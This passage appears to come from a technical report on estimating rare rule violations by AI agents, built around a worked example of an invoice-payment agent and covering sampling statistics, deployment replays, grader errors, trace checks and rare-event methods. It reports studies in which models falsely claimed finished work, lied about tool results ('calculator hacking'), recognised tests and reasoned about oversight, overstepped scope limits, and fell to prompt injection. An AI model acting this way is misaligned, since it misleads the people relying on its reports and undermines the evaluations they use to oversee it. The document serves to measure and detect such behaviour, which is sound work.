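Suppose the company writes 100 scenarios, each a task with fixed starting conditions, and runs each one 30 times. If all 3,000 runs are clean, the rule of three suggests an upper bound of 0.1% on the violation rate. But if the agent breaks the cap only on certain invoices, a thirtieth run on a harmless invoice adds almost no evidence.

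Statisticians describe this with a correlation r. It is 0 if two runs of the same scenario are no more alike than runs of different scenarios, and 1 if all runs of a scenario have the same outcome. With n runs in total and m runs per scenario, the effective sample size is

n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

For 3,000 runs, with m = 30 and r = 0.5, this is 3,000 / 15.5, or about 194 independent runs. The upper bound is then about 1.5%. The same 3,000 runs are worth more if the company spreads them over more scenarios:

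| Scenarios | Runs of each | Effective runs if r = 0.5 | Upper bound if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 30 | 194 | 1.5% |
| 300 | 10 | 545 | 0.55% |
| 1,000 | 3 | 1,500 | 0.2% |
| 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

Extra repeats cannot make up for a lack of scenarios. With 100 scenarios and r = 0.5, the effective sample size stays below 200 however many times the company runs each one.

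Kaur warns that the formula approximates a variance, so using its result in the clean-run bound is only a rule of thumb. The rule works when, for example, the agent breaks the cap in half of its runs on a few faulty scenarios and never on the others, which makes r about 0.5. Thirty clean runs on each of 100 scenarios make it almost certain that none of the 100 is faulty, so the company can say that at most 3% of all scenarios are faulty. Because the agent breaks the cap in only half of its runs on those, the overall violation rate is at most 1.5%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which the probability of a violation varies smoothly from one scenario to the next. With r = 0.5, that model gives a bound of about 0.75%, still more than seven times the naive figure.

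The company also can't estimate the correlation r from its clean result, because r measures how violations cluster within scenarios and there were no violations. The 3,000 clean runs are compatible with r = 0, which gives a bound of 0.1%, and with r = 1, which gives a bound of 3%. An estimate has to come from other data, such as runs of an earlier version of the agent that did break the rule.

Measurements of task success give some idea of the range. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. The correlation was between 0.30 and 0.77 on GAIA, a set of questions that require reasoning and tools, and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which requires combining several documents. Breaking a rule may be more repeatable than getting an answer right, since behaviour agreed across runs in at least 95% of cases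 in the earlier test of policy-invisible violations.

If the company has no estimate, it can assume the worst and count scenarios instead of runs. Running many new scenarios once each is better still. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that 100 questions with four runs each can give a standard error 68% lower than ten questions with 40 runs each, if differences between questions account for most of the variance. Repeated runs are useful for learning how much an agent varies, or when the company has run out of new scenarios.

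Scenarios that look new can also be near-copies. If the company generates 3,000 invoices from 120 templates, 25 from each, even a correlation of 0.1 within templates makes the 3,000 runs equivalent to about 880 independent ones and raises the bound from 0.1% to 0.34%.

A report on a test should therefore state what it counted. Kaur cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude 2, an old model, which reported harmful results for four of 328 prompts. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the documentation counted prompts, not responses. Readers can estimate the share of prompts that led to harmful responses (0.3 to 3.1%, with 95% confidence) but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

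### Replaying real conversations

A company that already runs an older agent has a sample of its operational profile in its logs. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested whether OpenAI could use such records to forecast how often a new model would misbehave. The method has four steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the old model, with identifying details removed.
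2. Cut each one off after a message from the user. What remains is the prefix.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Grade the replies and use the share with each kind of misbehaviour as the forecast. After release, grade real conversations in the same way and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It covered 20 categories, including harassment, falsely claiming to have finished work, and lying about tool results. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at its real rates, although the model was already in use. They made the forecasts for the earlier models in retrospect.

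The method predicted the direction of large changes well. Among categories of forbidden content, 13 rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and the replays got the direction right in 12 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of prompts that had caused trouble before, got seven right. The forecasts were also fairly close, with a median error of a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

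But for GPT-5.4, the replays were no better overall than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. They gave the better forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but their average score was slightly worse. They did better in eight of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

The largest error concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Using the previous model's rate of 11.0 as the forecast would have been off by a factor of only about three. If the company had set a limit of one violation in 10,000 runs, an agent with a forecast like this would have passed despite being well over the limit.

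Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 to find the cause of such errors. Because the prefixes and the model both matched the original conversations, any remaining difference came from the replay software. The software caused most of the largest errors. Without its effect, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5. Changes in what users asked for mattered less, but the models were similar, and a new product could change users' behaviour more.

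Rates also varied from week to week under the same model, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next. Updates to the model's standing instructions may explain part of this variation. The researchers concluded that the most recent conversations are probably the best sample. For the invoice agent, last month's invoices would then be a better sample than last year's.

Auditors usually have no access to a company's logs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. In 64% of comparisons, the public data still identified which of two models would misbehave less, compared with 50% for guessing.

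OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Forecasting such rare events requires other techniques.

### Simulated tools and recognisable tests

An agent's run is harder to replay than a single chat reply because it depends on databases, files and other systems that have since changed. The invoice agent would need a ledger, an inbox and a bank. Connecting an untested version of the agent to the real systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

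Williams and colleagues had a second model simulate the tools' responses in about 120,000 runs by coding agents inside OpenAI. They gave it four aids: the record of the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. A third model then saw a real and a simulated continuation of the same run and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the second model had no aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

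This shows that the simulation looked realistic to one model, but not that it gives the right violation rates. Some evidence on the rates came from replaying GPT-5.4's own runs with GPT-5.4, which produced similar misbehaviour rates to the real runs. The invoice agent's tools may be easier to simulate than a programmer's, since a copy of the accounting software can keep a real test ledger.

Realism also matters because a model may recognise a test and act differently. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work as real use or tests. They also searched its written reasoning for thoughts about oversight, such as what a grader might want:

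| Source of the runs | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.1% | 0.08% |
| Conventional tests | 99 to 100% | 0.8 to 76% |

The conventional tests ranged from mathematics problems to scenarios designed to tempt a model into deception. Obvious cues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py", seem to explain most of the classifications. An invoice from "Test Supplier Ltd" for exactly 1,000 euros could also suggest to a model that it is being tested. The first column shows whether the model can recognise a test when asked, and the second whether it thinks about oversight unprompted, which is closer to the real concern. Replays avoid most of these cues, but even a pass supported by many runs cannot cover a system that behaves differently outside the test.

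### How grading errors change the result

The same model graders labelled the replayed and the real ChatGPT replies, so the study compared how often they flagged each set. A forecast of the flag rate can be accurate even if the graders missed some misbehaviour or flagged replies that contained none.

Two numbers describe a grader's errors. Sensitivity (Se) is the share of real violations that it flags, and specificity (Sp) is the share of innocent runs that it leaves alone. If p is the true violation rate, the share of runs that the grader flags is

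q = Se · p + (1 − Sp)(1 − p)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies it to model graders.

Missed violations have a modest effect on a clean result as long as the company knows what share of violations the grader misses. If the grader catches 80% of violations and never raises a false alarm, an upper bound of 0.1% on the flagged rate becomes an upper bound of 0.125% on the true rate (0.1% / 0.8).

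False alarms distort the measured violation rate more when violations are rare. A grader with a false-alarm rate of 0.5% will flag about 15 of 3,000 runs with no violations. If those flags are counted as violations, the upper bound on the violation rate is 0.77%, so an agent that never broke the rule would fail any limit below that. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) makes the same point about moderating online content. If 0.1% of items break a rule and the false-alarm rate is also 0.1%, about half of the flags are false.

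The formula can subtract the false alarms only if somebody has measured their rate precisely. Suppose the company has a person check 200 innocent runs and finds that the grader flagged one. The estimated false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but the 95% interval runs from 0.01% to 2.8%. In 3,000 innocent runs, that could mean anywhere from no flags to more than 80. Having a person read all the flagged runs is more practical, since there are only about 15. The person also has to read a sample of the unflagged runs to find out what the grader missed.

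Some graders miss most violations. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. In one batch of conversations, human reviewers found nine recurring problems, of which the automated check had caught two. In a batch of 100 conversations, the check flagged none, while the reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The formula can't correct such a result, because with q = 0 it gives a rate of zero or less whatever the sensitivity is. A clean result therefore means little until somebody has shown that the grader can detect violations.

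The model grader had detected many of the problems. In a later set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125. Of these notes, 114 concerned the shopping cart or the confirmation of an order, but the scoring form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and the grader filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice. The scores did not affect the final verdict, because the developers had programmed it to fail a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a few fixed conditions. All 220 conversations passed. A company can find this kind of fault by planting a few known violations in the test and checking whether they reach the final report.

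Repeating a rating with the same model adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) had models rate each item ten times and calculated the effective number of ratings with the same formula as for repeated runs. Ten ratings gave as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, because a model that rates an item wrongly once usually does so again.

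### Final states, traces and model graders

A grader can examine the final state, such as the ledger after the run, or the trace, the record of every tool call and result. A fixed program can check either if the rule is precise enough. Otherwise, a model or a person has to judge the trace.

Final-state checks can miss a large share of violations. *ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 30 computer-security tasks with stated limits on what they could touch. An agent could reach the goal only by overstepping the limits, so every completed task proved a violation. Checking for task completion found 227 violations in 1,440 runs. A model grader that read the traces of the other runs reported 331 more. In 46 of those, the agent obtained the forbidden information but never handed it in. In the other 285, it overstepped the limits without obtaining the information.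 These numbers do not estimate violation rates in ordinary work, because the tasks left no permitted way to succeed.

Some of the 331 were false alarms. Without seeing the grader's verdicts, an expert read 100 runs that had passed the final-state check, half of which the grader had flagged. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flags and found no violations in the other 50 runs. Adjusted for the real proportion of flags, this gives a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the final-state check found violations in 9.4% of runs, and the grader flagged 22.7% of the rest. Correcting for false alarms reduces that 22.7% to (0.227 + 0.905 − 1) / 0.905, or 14.6%, and the model's total violation rate from 30% to 23%.

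The correction depends on the accuracy of the audit. On an earlier set of 100 traces labelled by five people, the same grader's specificity was 65.4%, mostly because of cases on which the people also disagreed. With that figure, the formula would give Opus a negative violation rate. The measured sensitivity of 100% is also uncertain. If the 50 unflagged runs in the audit were a random sample, finding no violations in them is still consistent with violations in up to 5.8% of all 882 unflagged runs, or about 51.

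Fixed programs that check traces avoid this uncertainty, but someone has to write the checks correctly. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) automates much of this work for agents that must follow a written manual. In the paper's example, a manual for buying hardware requires staff to use warehouse stock before ordering more. A language model reads the passage, invents a request for a monitor that is in stock, and writes checks for the trace. One check fails any run that creates a purchase order. Another requires the agent to look up the inventory before it assigns someone to fetch the monitor.

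The model may misread the manual, so it separately writes a formal description of the same passage, stating when each tool may be used and what it changes. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical formulas, then looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes the checks but breaks the formal description. It also looks for sequences that the description allows but only one check rejects. Each conflict points to an error in either the checks or the description. The system repairs the error and tries again, for up to five rounds, and leaves unresolved cases to a person.

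Of 703 generated test cases, 285 survived, from six fields including airline service and cabin safety. Anand and colleagues did not repair the unresolved cases by hand, but they read every case the solver had accepted and found none in which the checks and the description shared a misreading. Agreement between the checks and the description is good evidence that the checks are right, but not proof, because the same model wrote both and could have misread something the same way twice. The solver also can't find conflicts that need more than 16 steps.

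They then ran agents based on six models five times on each case. About 76% of the 10,895 failed checks involved a required tool call that was missing from the trace. A final-state check would often miss such an omission. If the invoice agent pays a genuine invoice without comparing it with the purchase order, the ledger looks the same as if the agent had compared them.

The company's four rules need different combinations of these methods:

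| Rule | Final state | Fixed check of the trace | Model or human grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment cap | Sufficient if the ledger also keeps reversed payments | Sufficient | Not needed |
| Personal data | Shows which emails went out | Finds outside recipients | Judges whether the text contains personal data |
| Confirmation | Shows that an email exists | Shows that it followed the payment | Judges whether it confirms the payment |
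| Equal treatment | Gives payment dates to compare across runs | Shows differences in handling | Judges which suppliers are comparable |

### What the trace has to record

A check can only use what the trace contains. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, tested this on recorded runs from existing security benchmarks, without rerunning the agents. They wrote five general rules, most of which required prior approval for a type of risky action, such as deleting data, paying money or sending out information. An established monitoring program or an equivalent checker then applied the rules to the traces.

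On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of 1,931 successful attacks. They also flagged 36 of 123 innocent runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, which most resemble the invoice agent's work, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of innocent runs.

The rules were logically sound, but the traces recorded no approvals or times. Without recorded approvals, a rule against payment without approval flags every payment. The approvals were missing because the user in this benchmark sends the agent a single message and cannot respond to a proposed action. In another benchmark, τ-bench, users talk to the agent throughout the task, and 52.5% of 1,980 traces contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything.

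A more specific rule did better where the trace held the necessary data. Kekatos and colleagues compared two banking runs with the same three steps: read the inbox, look up past transactions, send money. One run sent money to a supplier the account had paid before, and the other sent it to an account number that appeared only in the text of an email. A rule that flagged only payments to unknown recipients cut false alarms from 44% to 24% of innocent runs, but detection also fell, from 79% to 70%. Because outsiders can write some of the text in a trace, such a rule should treat a recipient as known only if the recipient's details came from a lookup the agent made.

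Kekatos and colleagues propose that every entry in a trace record twelve things: the time, the actor, the tool, the action, the object, the recipient, the source of the data, any approval, the session, the state before and after, and how far the source can be trusted. To check the invoice agent's rules, for example, a program needs times to add up one day's payments or decide that a confirmation is late, and it needs recipients to tell an outsider from a colleague. Before the test begins, the company should decide what the agent's software will record, because if the trace lacks the data needed to check a rule, even thousands of clean runs are no evidence that the agent follows it.

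## Estimating the probability of rare harmful actions

Plain sampling is impractical for very rare violations, since excluding a rate of one in a million takes about three million clean runs. Structural engineers and financial analysts estimate the probability of such events with fewer runs by making the event more common in the test and correcting for this afterwards, approaching it through a series of less rare events, or extrapolating from near misses. Since 2024, researchers have adapted these methods to language models, but have mostly tested them on single answers rather than agents' runs.

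### Rare outputs and rare inputs

A violation can be rare because the agent seldom commits it on any task, or because the tasks that trigger it seldom come up. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) points out that most safety evaluations vary the inputs but sample only one or a few answers for each.

Work on language models began with rare inputs. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) used tiny models of one to four layers at a temperature of zero, so all randomness came from the input. The inputs were random strings, for example of English words or Python code, and the rare event was the model choosing a particular next token. They ran about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind to establish the true probabilities. They then selected tokens with probabilities between one in a billion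 and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 calls to the model.

The best methods sampled inputs that were more likely to trigger the token. The second-best methods fitted a distribution to the model's internal scores and extended it into the tail. Both approaches beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the first approach will probably give an estimate of zero if the search can't find any input that triggers the behaviour.

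### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws its runs from a substitute for the agent, called the proposal, which breaks the rule more often. It then gives each violation a weight that corrects for the difference. Let P(y) be the probability that the agent produces run y, and Q(y) the probability that the proposal does. Let h(y) be 1 if the run breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The violation rate is the sum of P(y) · h(y) over all possible runs, and multiplying and dividing by Q(y) leaves it unchanged:

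p = Σ P(y) · h(y) = Σ Q(y) · [P(y) / Q(y)] · h(y)

The right-hand sum is an average over the proposal's runs, so a tester can estimate it from k of them:

p̂ = (1/k) · Σᵢ [P(yᵢ) / Q(yᵢ)] · h(yᵢ)

The ratio in brackets is the weight. The estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every violation that the agent can. Suppose that only two outcomes are possible:

| Outcome | Probability with the agent | Probability with the proposal | Weight |
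|---|---|---|---|
| Correct payment | 99.9% | 50% | 1.998 |
| Forbidden payment | 0.1% | 50% | 0.002 |

If 48 of 100 runs of the proposal end in a forbidden payment, the estimate is 48 × 0.002 / 100, or 0.096%. Its standard error is about 0.01 percentage points. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 runs to be as precise.

The example is circular because the tester has to know the 0.1% to calculate the weight. With a real model, many different texts break the rule. The tester can calculate the probability of each sampled text by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, without knowing the total probability of all the forbidden texts.

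Angell and colleagues applied the method to 313 harmful requests, such as one for an email that would trick people into revealing bank details. First they compared a single answer at a temperature of zero with 10,000 random answers to the same request. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer from each of five small open models:

| Model | Single answer | 10,000 answers |
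|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from grading errors, since another model graded the answers. If that model wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless.

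Angell and colleagues then used an altered version of each model, which gave harmful answers more often, as the proposal. The weighted estimates matched those from 10,000 plain samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison provides little evidence about rarer answers, because 10,000 plain samples will often contain none, and the comparison excluded requests where that happened.

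Small changes to the input had large effects. Another model rewrote each request in 25 ways without trying to make it more persuasive. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one invoice may therefore be a poor guide to the risk from the same invoice in another supplier's wording.

The method requires the probability of each answer under both models, and Angell and colleagues also needed the model's weights to build the proposal. A company that rents its model usually has no access to the weights. Even with full access, the estimate can be far too low if the proposal neglects one type of failure. Suppose that the invoice agent can break the cap in two ways:

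| Type of breach | Probability with the agent | Probability with the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a duplicate invoice | 0.02% | 50% | 0.0004 |
| Splitting one payment into two | 0.08% | 0.001% | 80 |

A test of 100 runs will contain about 50 duplicate payments and almost certainly no split payments, so the estimate will be about 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. In about one test in 1,000, a split payment will appear and raise the estimate to about 80%. The average over many tests is correct, but nearly every test will give an estimate that is much too low, and repeated tests will agree.

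Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) try to limit the same danger in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They trained the proposal to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing from the original model. To check their estimates, they chose simple events with known probabilities, such as a certain token appearing in a text of up to 50 tokens. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, their method needed about 1,100 samples with a GPT-2 model to come within a factor of ten of the true probability 95% of the time, while plain sampling would have needed 92 million. Even counting the training of the proposal, the method was about 950 times more efficient.

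How much computation the method saves depends on how rare and how simple the event is. When the event was the appearance of three given words in the same text, the method needed more computation than plain sampling for probabilities above about one in 10,000. Yang and colleagues also tried a method from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which explores texts through a chain of small changes. It accurately estimated the probabilities of moderately rare events but found no cases of events with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

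### Sampling the tasks most likely to fail

A company can also apply importance sampling to its choice of tasks, which lets it calculate the weights without the model's probabilities. If 2% of the company's invoices are in a foreign currency but half of its test invoices are, a violation on a foreign-currency invoice has a weight of 0.02 / 0.5 = 0.04, and a violation on any other invoice has a weight of 0.98 / 0.5 = 1.96.

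This saves more runs when the violations are more concentrated. Suppose the overall violation rate is 0.1%. If every violation involves a foreign currency, the company needs about 26 times fewer runs for the same precision. If a fifth of the violations are spread over the other invoices, it needs only 2.4 times fewer, because each of those violations has a large weight and adds a lot of noise to the estimate.

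*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) found that failures on school mathematics problems often clustered around one value. The researchers varied the names and numbers in nine word problems to make about 100,000 versions of each. In one problem about juggling, 82% of GPT-OSS 20B's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

Because a tester seldom knows the troublesome values in advance, Kim and colleagues learned them with the cross-entropy method:

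1. Draw versions of the problem at random and run the model on them.
2. Keep the versions on which the model failed, and make the values they contain more likely in the next draw.
3. Repeat for ten rounds.
4. Mix the result with the original distribution, so that every version can still come up, and use the mixture as the proposal.

The relative standard error, which is the standard error divided by the estimate, was mostly around 1%, with a few values as high as 5%. For a failure rate of 0.05%, plain sampling would take about 20 million runs to reach a relative standard error of 1%. On one problem, three models all scored above 99.9% but had different estimated failure rates. GPT-OSS 20B failed on 0.025% of versions of the problem, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.033% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.061%.

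The largest saving was a factor of 156, but the company should expect much less. Each model answered every question several times, and a failure meant that the majority answer was wrong. The factor of 156 came from Gemini with 16 votes, and with four votes on the same problem the method saved almost nothing. Voting removes random mistakes and leaves those that particular inputs reliably cause, which are the ones the method can learn to target. The invoice agent's first payment takes effect without a vote, so the agent's random mistakes would remain.

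Kim and colleagues also reported only the settings where their confidence intervals were reliable over 100 repetitions. They could check reliability because they had a reference rate from a billion resampled answers, which a company testing a new agent would not have.

### Reaching a rare event in stages

Subset simulation, which structural engineers have used for more than two decades, divides a rare event into a series of more common ones. It needs a measure of how close each case came to failure. For the payment cap, the company could use the day's total to the supplier as a percentage of the cap:

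1. Draw 1,000 scenarios from the operational profile and run the agent on each. Suppose that the top 100 reach at least 60% of the cap.
2. Make small random changes to those 100 scenarios, and reject any change that takes the total below 60%. Continue until there are 1,000 scenarios again. Suppose that the top 100 now reach 75%.
3. Do the same from 75%. Suppose that the top 100 reach 90%.
4. Do the same from 90%. This time, 300 of the 1,000 scenarios exceed the cap.

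The violation rate is the probability of reaching 60%, times the probability of going on from 60% to 75%, and so on:

p = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003

This takes 3,700 runs, because each later stage reuses 100 scenarios from the previous stage. The same number of plain runs would produce about one violation on average. The random changes have to follow the operational profile, so that common scenarios still come up more often than unusual ones within each stage.

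Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, built a version called RARETRAP for models that a tester can reach only through prompts and answers. It measures two behaviours that have natural scales, namely very long answers and extreme repetition. Small changes to a text are hard to define, so RARETRAP changes a list of 200 random numbers and converts the list into a prompt with the help of a second, smaller model. For two commercial models, it estimated how often such prompts produced very long answers:

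| Model and reasoning effort | Minimum length | Estimated probability | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 tokens | 1.3% | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 tokens | 0.034% | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 tokens | 0.023% | 3,700 |

These estimates are not failure rates in ordinary use. The prompts are strings of tokens picked by a random procedure, and the provider's safety filter blocked 73% of them before they reached Claude. In tests on ten open models, using a different small model to generate the prompts changed some estimates by a factor of up to 100. Eshra and colleagues therefore describe the results as reference measures for comparing models. They checked four estimates for open models against plain sampling and found that they agreed, but do not claim accuracy for much rarer events.

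The personal-data rule is harder to divide into stages than the payment cap, because an email either contains personal data or doesn't, with no obvious partial progress to measure. For attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules, *SCARCE* (2026) addresses this by learning a measure of closeness from data. It estimates the probability of a violation per turn when a given share of users are hostile. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the model's internal activity to guide the stages, and reports fewer estimates of zero. A learned measure adds uncertainty, and the second method requires access to the model's internals.

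Stages can also apply to the model's random choices on a single input. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), the original model writes many answers in parallel, and a program pauses them at intervals to drop some and copy others. Suppose it starts 100 answers, each with a weight of 0.01. At the first pause, 98 look harmless and two look suspect, meaning they might become harmful. The program continues with 50 copies from each group. Each group keeps its total weight, so each harmless-looking answer now has a weight of 0.98 / 50, or 0.0196, and each suspect answer has a weight of 0.02 / 50, or 0.0004. If five of the suspect answers turn out harmful and no others do, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. Without the extra copies, the two original suspect answers would probably both have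 turned out harmless.

Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the program groups the answers. A poor grouping only makes it noisier. The method doesn't need an altered model, although their groupings used the model's internal activity.

### Extrapolating to the volume of use

A company may also want to know how bad the worst of its future tasks will be. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast this from a small test in which nothing need have gone wrong. Their starting point is the elicitation probability, the probability that the model shows the behaviour on a given input. It is rarely exactly zero, so even inputs that never caused a failure can be ranked by risk. The method extends the pattern among the riskiest inputs:

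1. Measure the elicitation probability pᵢ of each of m inputs.
2. Convert each one to a score, ψᵢ = −ln(−ln pᵢ). Higher probabilities give higher scores.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate S, the share of all inputs that score at least as high. For the top score among 1,000 inputs, S is about 1 in 1,000.
4. Fit a straight line through the ten points, ln S = aψ + b.
5. For a deployment with n inputs, extend the line to S = 1/n, read off the score and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

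The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows a Gumbel distribution, whose tail is nearly straight on this scale.

Suppose the company tests 1,000 invoices. One in 100 has a violation probability of at least one in a million, and the riskiest has a probability of one in 10,000. A line through these two points gives the following forecast:

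| Share of invoices | Score | Violation probability of at least | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.63 | 0.0001% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.22 | 0.01% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.81 | 0.2% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.41 | 1.7% | Forecast |
| 1 in a million | −1.00 | 6.5% | Forecast |

The riskiest invoice in a month of 10,000 tasks would have a violation probability of around 0.2%, and the riskiest in ten months would have a probability of around 1.7%.

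The company also needs the aggregate risk, the probability that at least one of n tasks ends in a violation:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The aggregate risk can be high even if no single task is very risky, just as small risks can add up within a single run. To forecast it, Jones and colleagues simulate the n inputs, using the measured probabilities for ordinary inputs and the extended line for the riskiest ones.

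The forecasts were tested on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using older Claude models. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so some forecasts were off by far more than a factor of ten. The method underestimated the probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. For aggregate risk, with 1,000 test inputs, the method's average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

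An agent with a forecast of one in 100,000 may have a true rate of one in 5,000, and an error of this size matters when a company compares the forecast with a limit. For compliance, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high, because an unsafe agent can then pass the check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes scoring forecasting methods with different penalties for underestimates and overestimates.

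Jones and colleagues tested deployments at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation, with both drawn from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, later tried the method on real user prompts that a filter had marked as toxic. They measured the probability that the answer began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

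Schwarzer and Niekum divide the error into three parts. The first is noise, which arises because the ten highest scores in a small test depend on luck. The second arises if the true tail is curved, which can make the line too high or too low. The third arises when the deployment contains a rare kind of input that the test lacks. The line then describes only the ordinary inputs and underestimates the worst case. If one invoice in 5,000 is of a kind that confuses the agent, a test of 300 has a 94% chance of containing none, while a month of work contains two on average.

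They propose changing the model so that its worst cases are easier to predict. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast's error. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared error by a factor of about 60, compared with less than six for training directly against leaks.

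The model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer. In this game the score was the probability that the answer's first token was the password. When Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer answers from one original model, 388 contained the password, and in 170 of those it appeared only after the first token. None of the trained model's longer answers contained it, so the improvement was real in this case, but the first token alone would not have shown that.

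### From single answers to whole runs

Importance sampling becomes less reliable as runs get longer, because a run's weight is a product with one factor for every token. If each of 1,000 tokens is 1% more likely under the agent than under the proposal, the weight is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and if each is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few runs with very large weights can then determine the estimate. Yang and colleagues warn about this with agents in mind, but their longest texts had 50 tokens, and a run of the invoice agent may have thousands.

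Angell and colleagues give a formula for conversations with several turns but have not tested it. The weight depends only on the probabilities of the model's own text, because the user's replies have the same probabilities whichever model produced the conversation so far. The same reasoning would apply to the agent's tool responses. The tester still needs a simulated user or simulated tools that behave realistically even after the unusual actions a proposal model would take.

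Methods that copy promising runs have to restart an agent in the middle of a task, which is difficult in practice. *MiRL* (2026), which describes a method for training agents that work in a computer terminal, explains that restarting requires both a record of the agent's text and the state of its container, the isolated system in which it works, at that step. Saving that state at every step would take a great deal of storage, and rerunning the commands may not recreate it, because in many containers the same command can give different results. Restarting the invoice agent is easier if its tools are simulated, because a test ledger and an inbox are small enough to copy.

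Schwarzer and Niekum did forecast risk over whole runs, though for a much simpler agent that had to cross a grid to reach a goal without stepping into traps. The risk score measured how far the agent's result over a whole run fell short of the best possible. About 0.15% of the layouts contained many traps, so a test of 96 layouts usually included none of these, while a deployment of 1,920 included about three. Training the agent to be predictable reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of 14, and training it to perform better reduced the error by a factor of 15. Schwarzer and Niekum could calculate the risk of each layout exactly, which nobody can do for an agent that reads emails and pays invoices.

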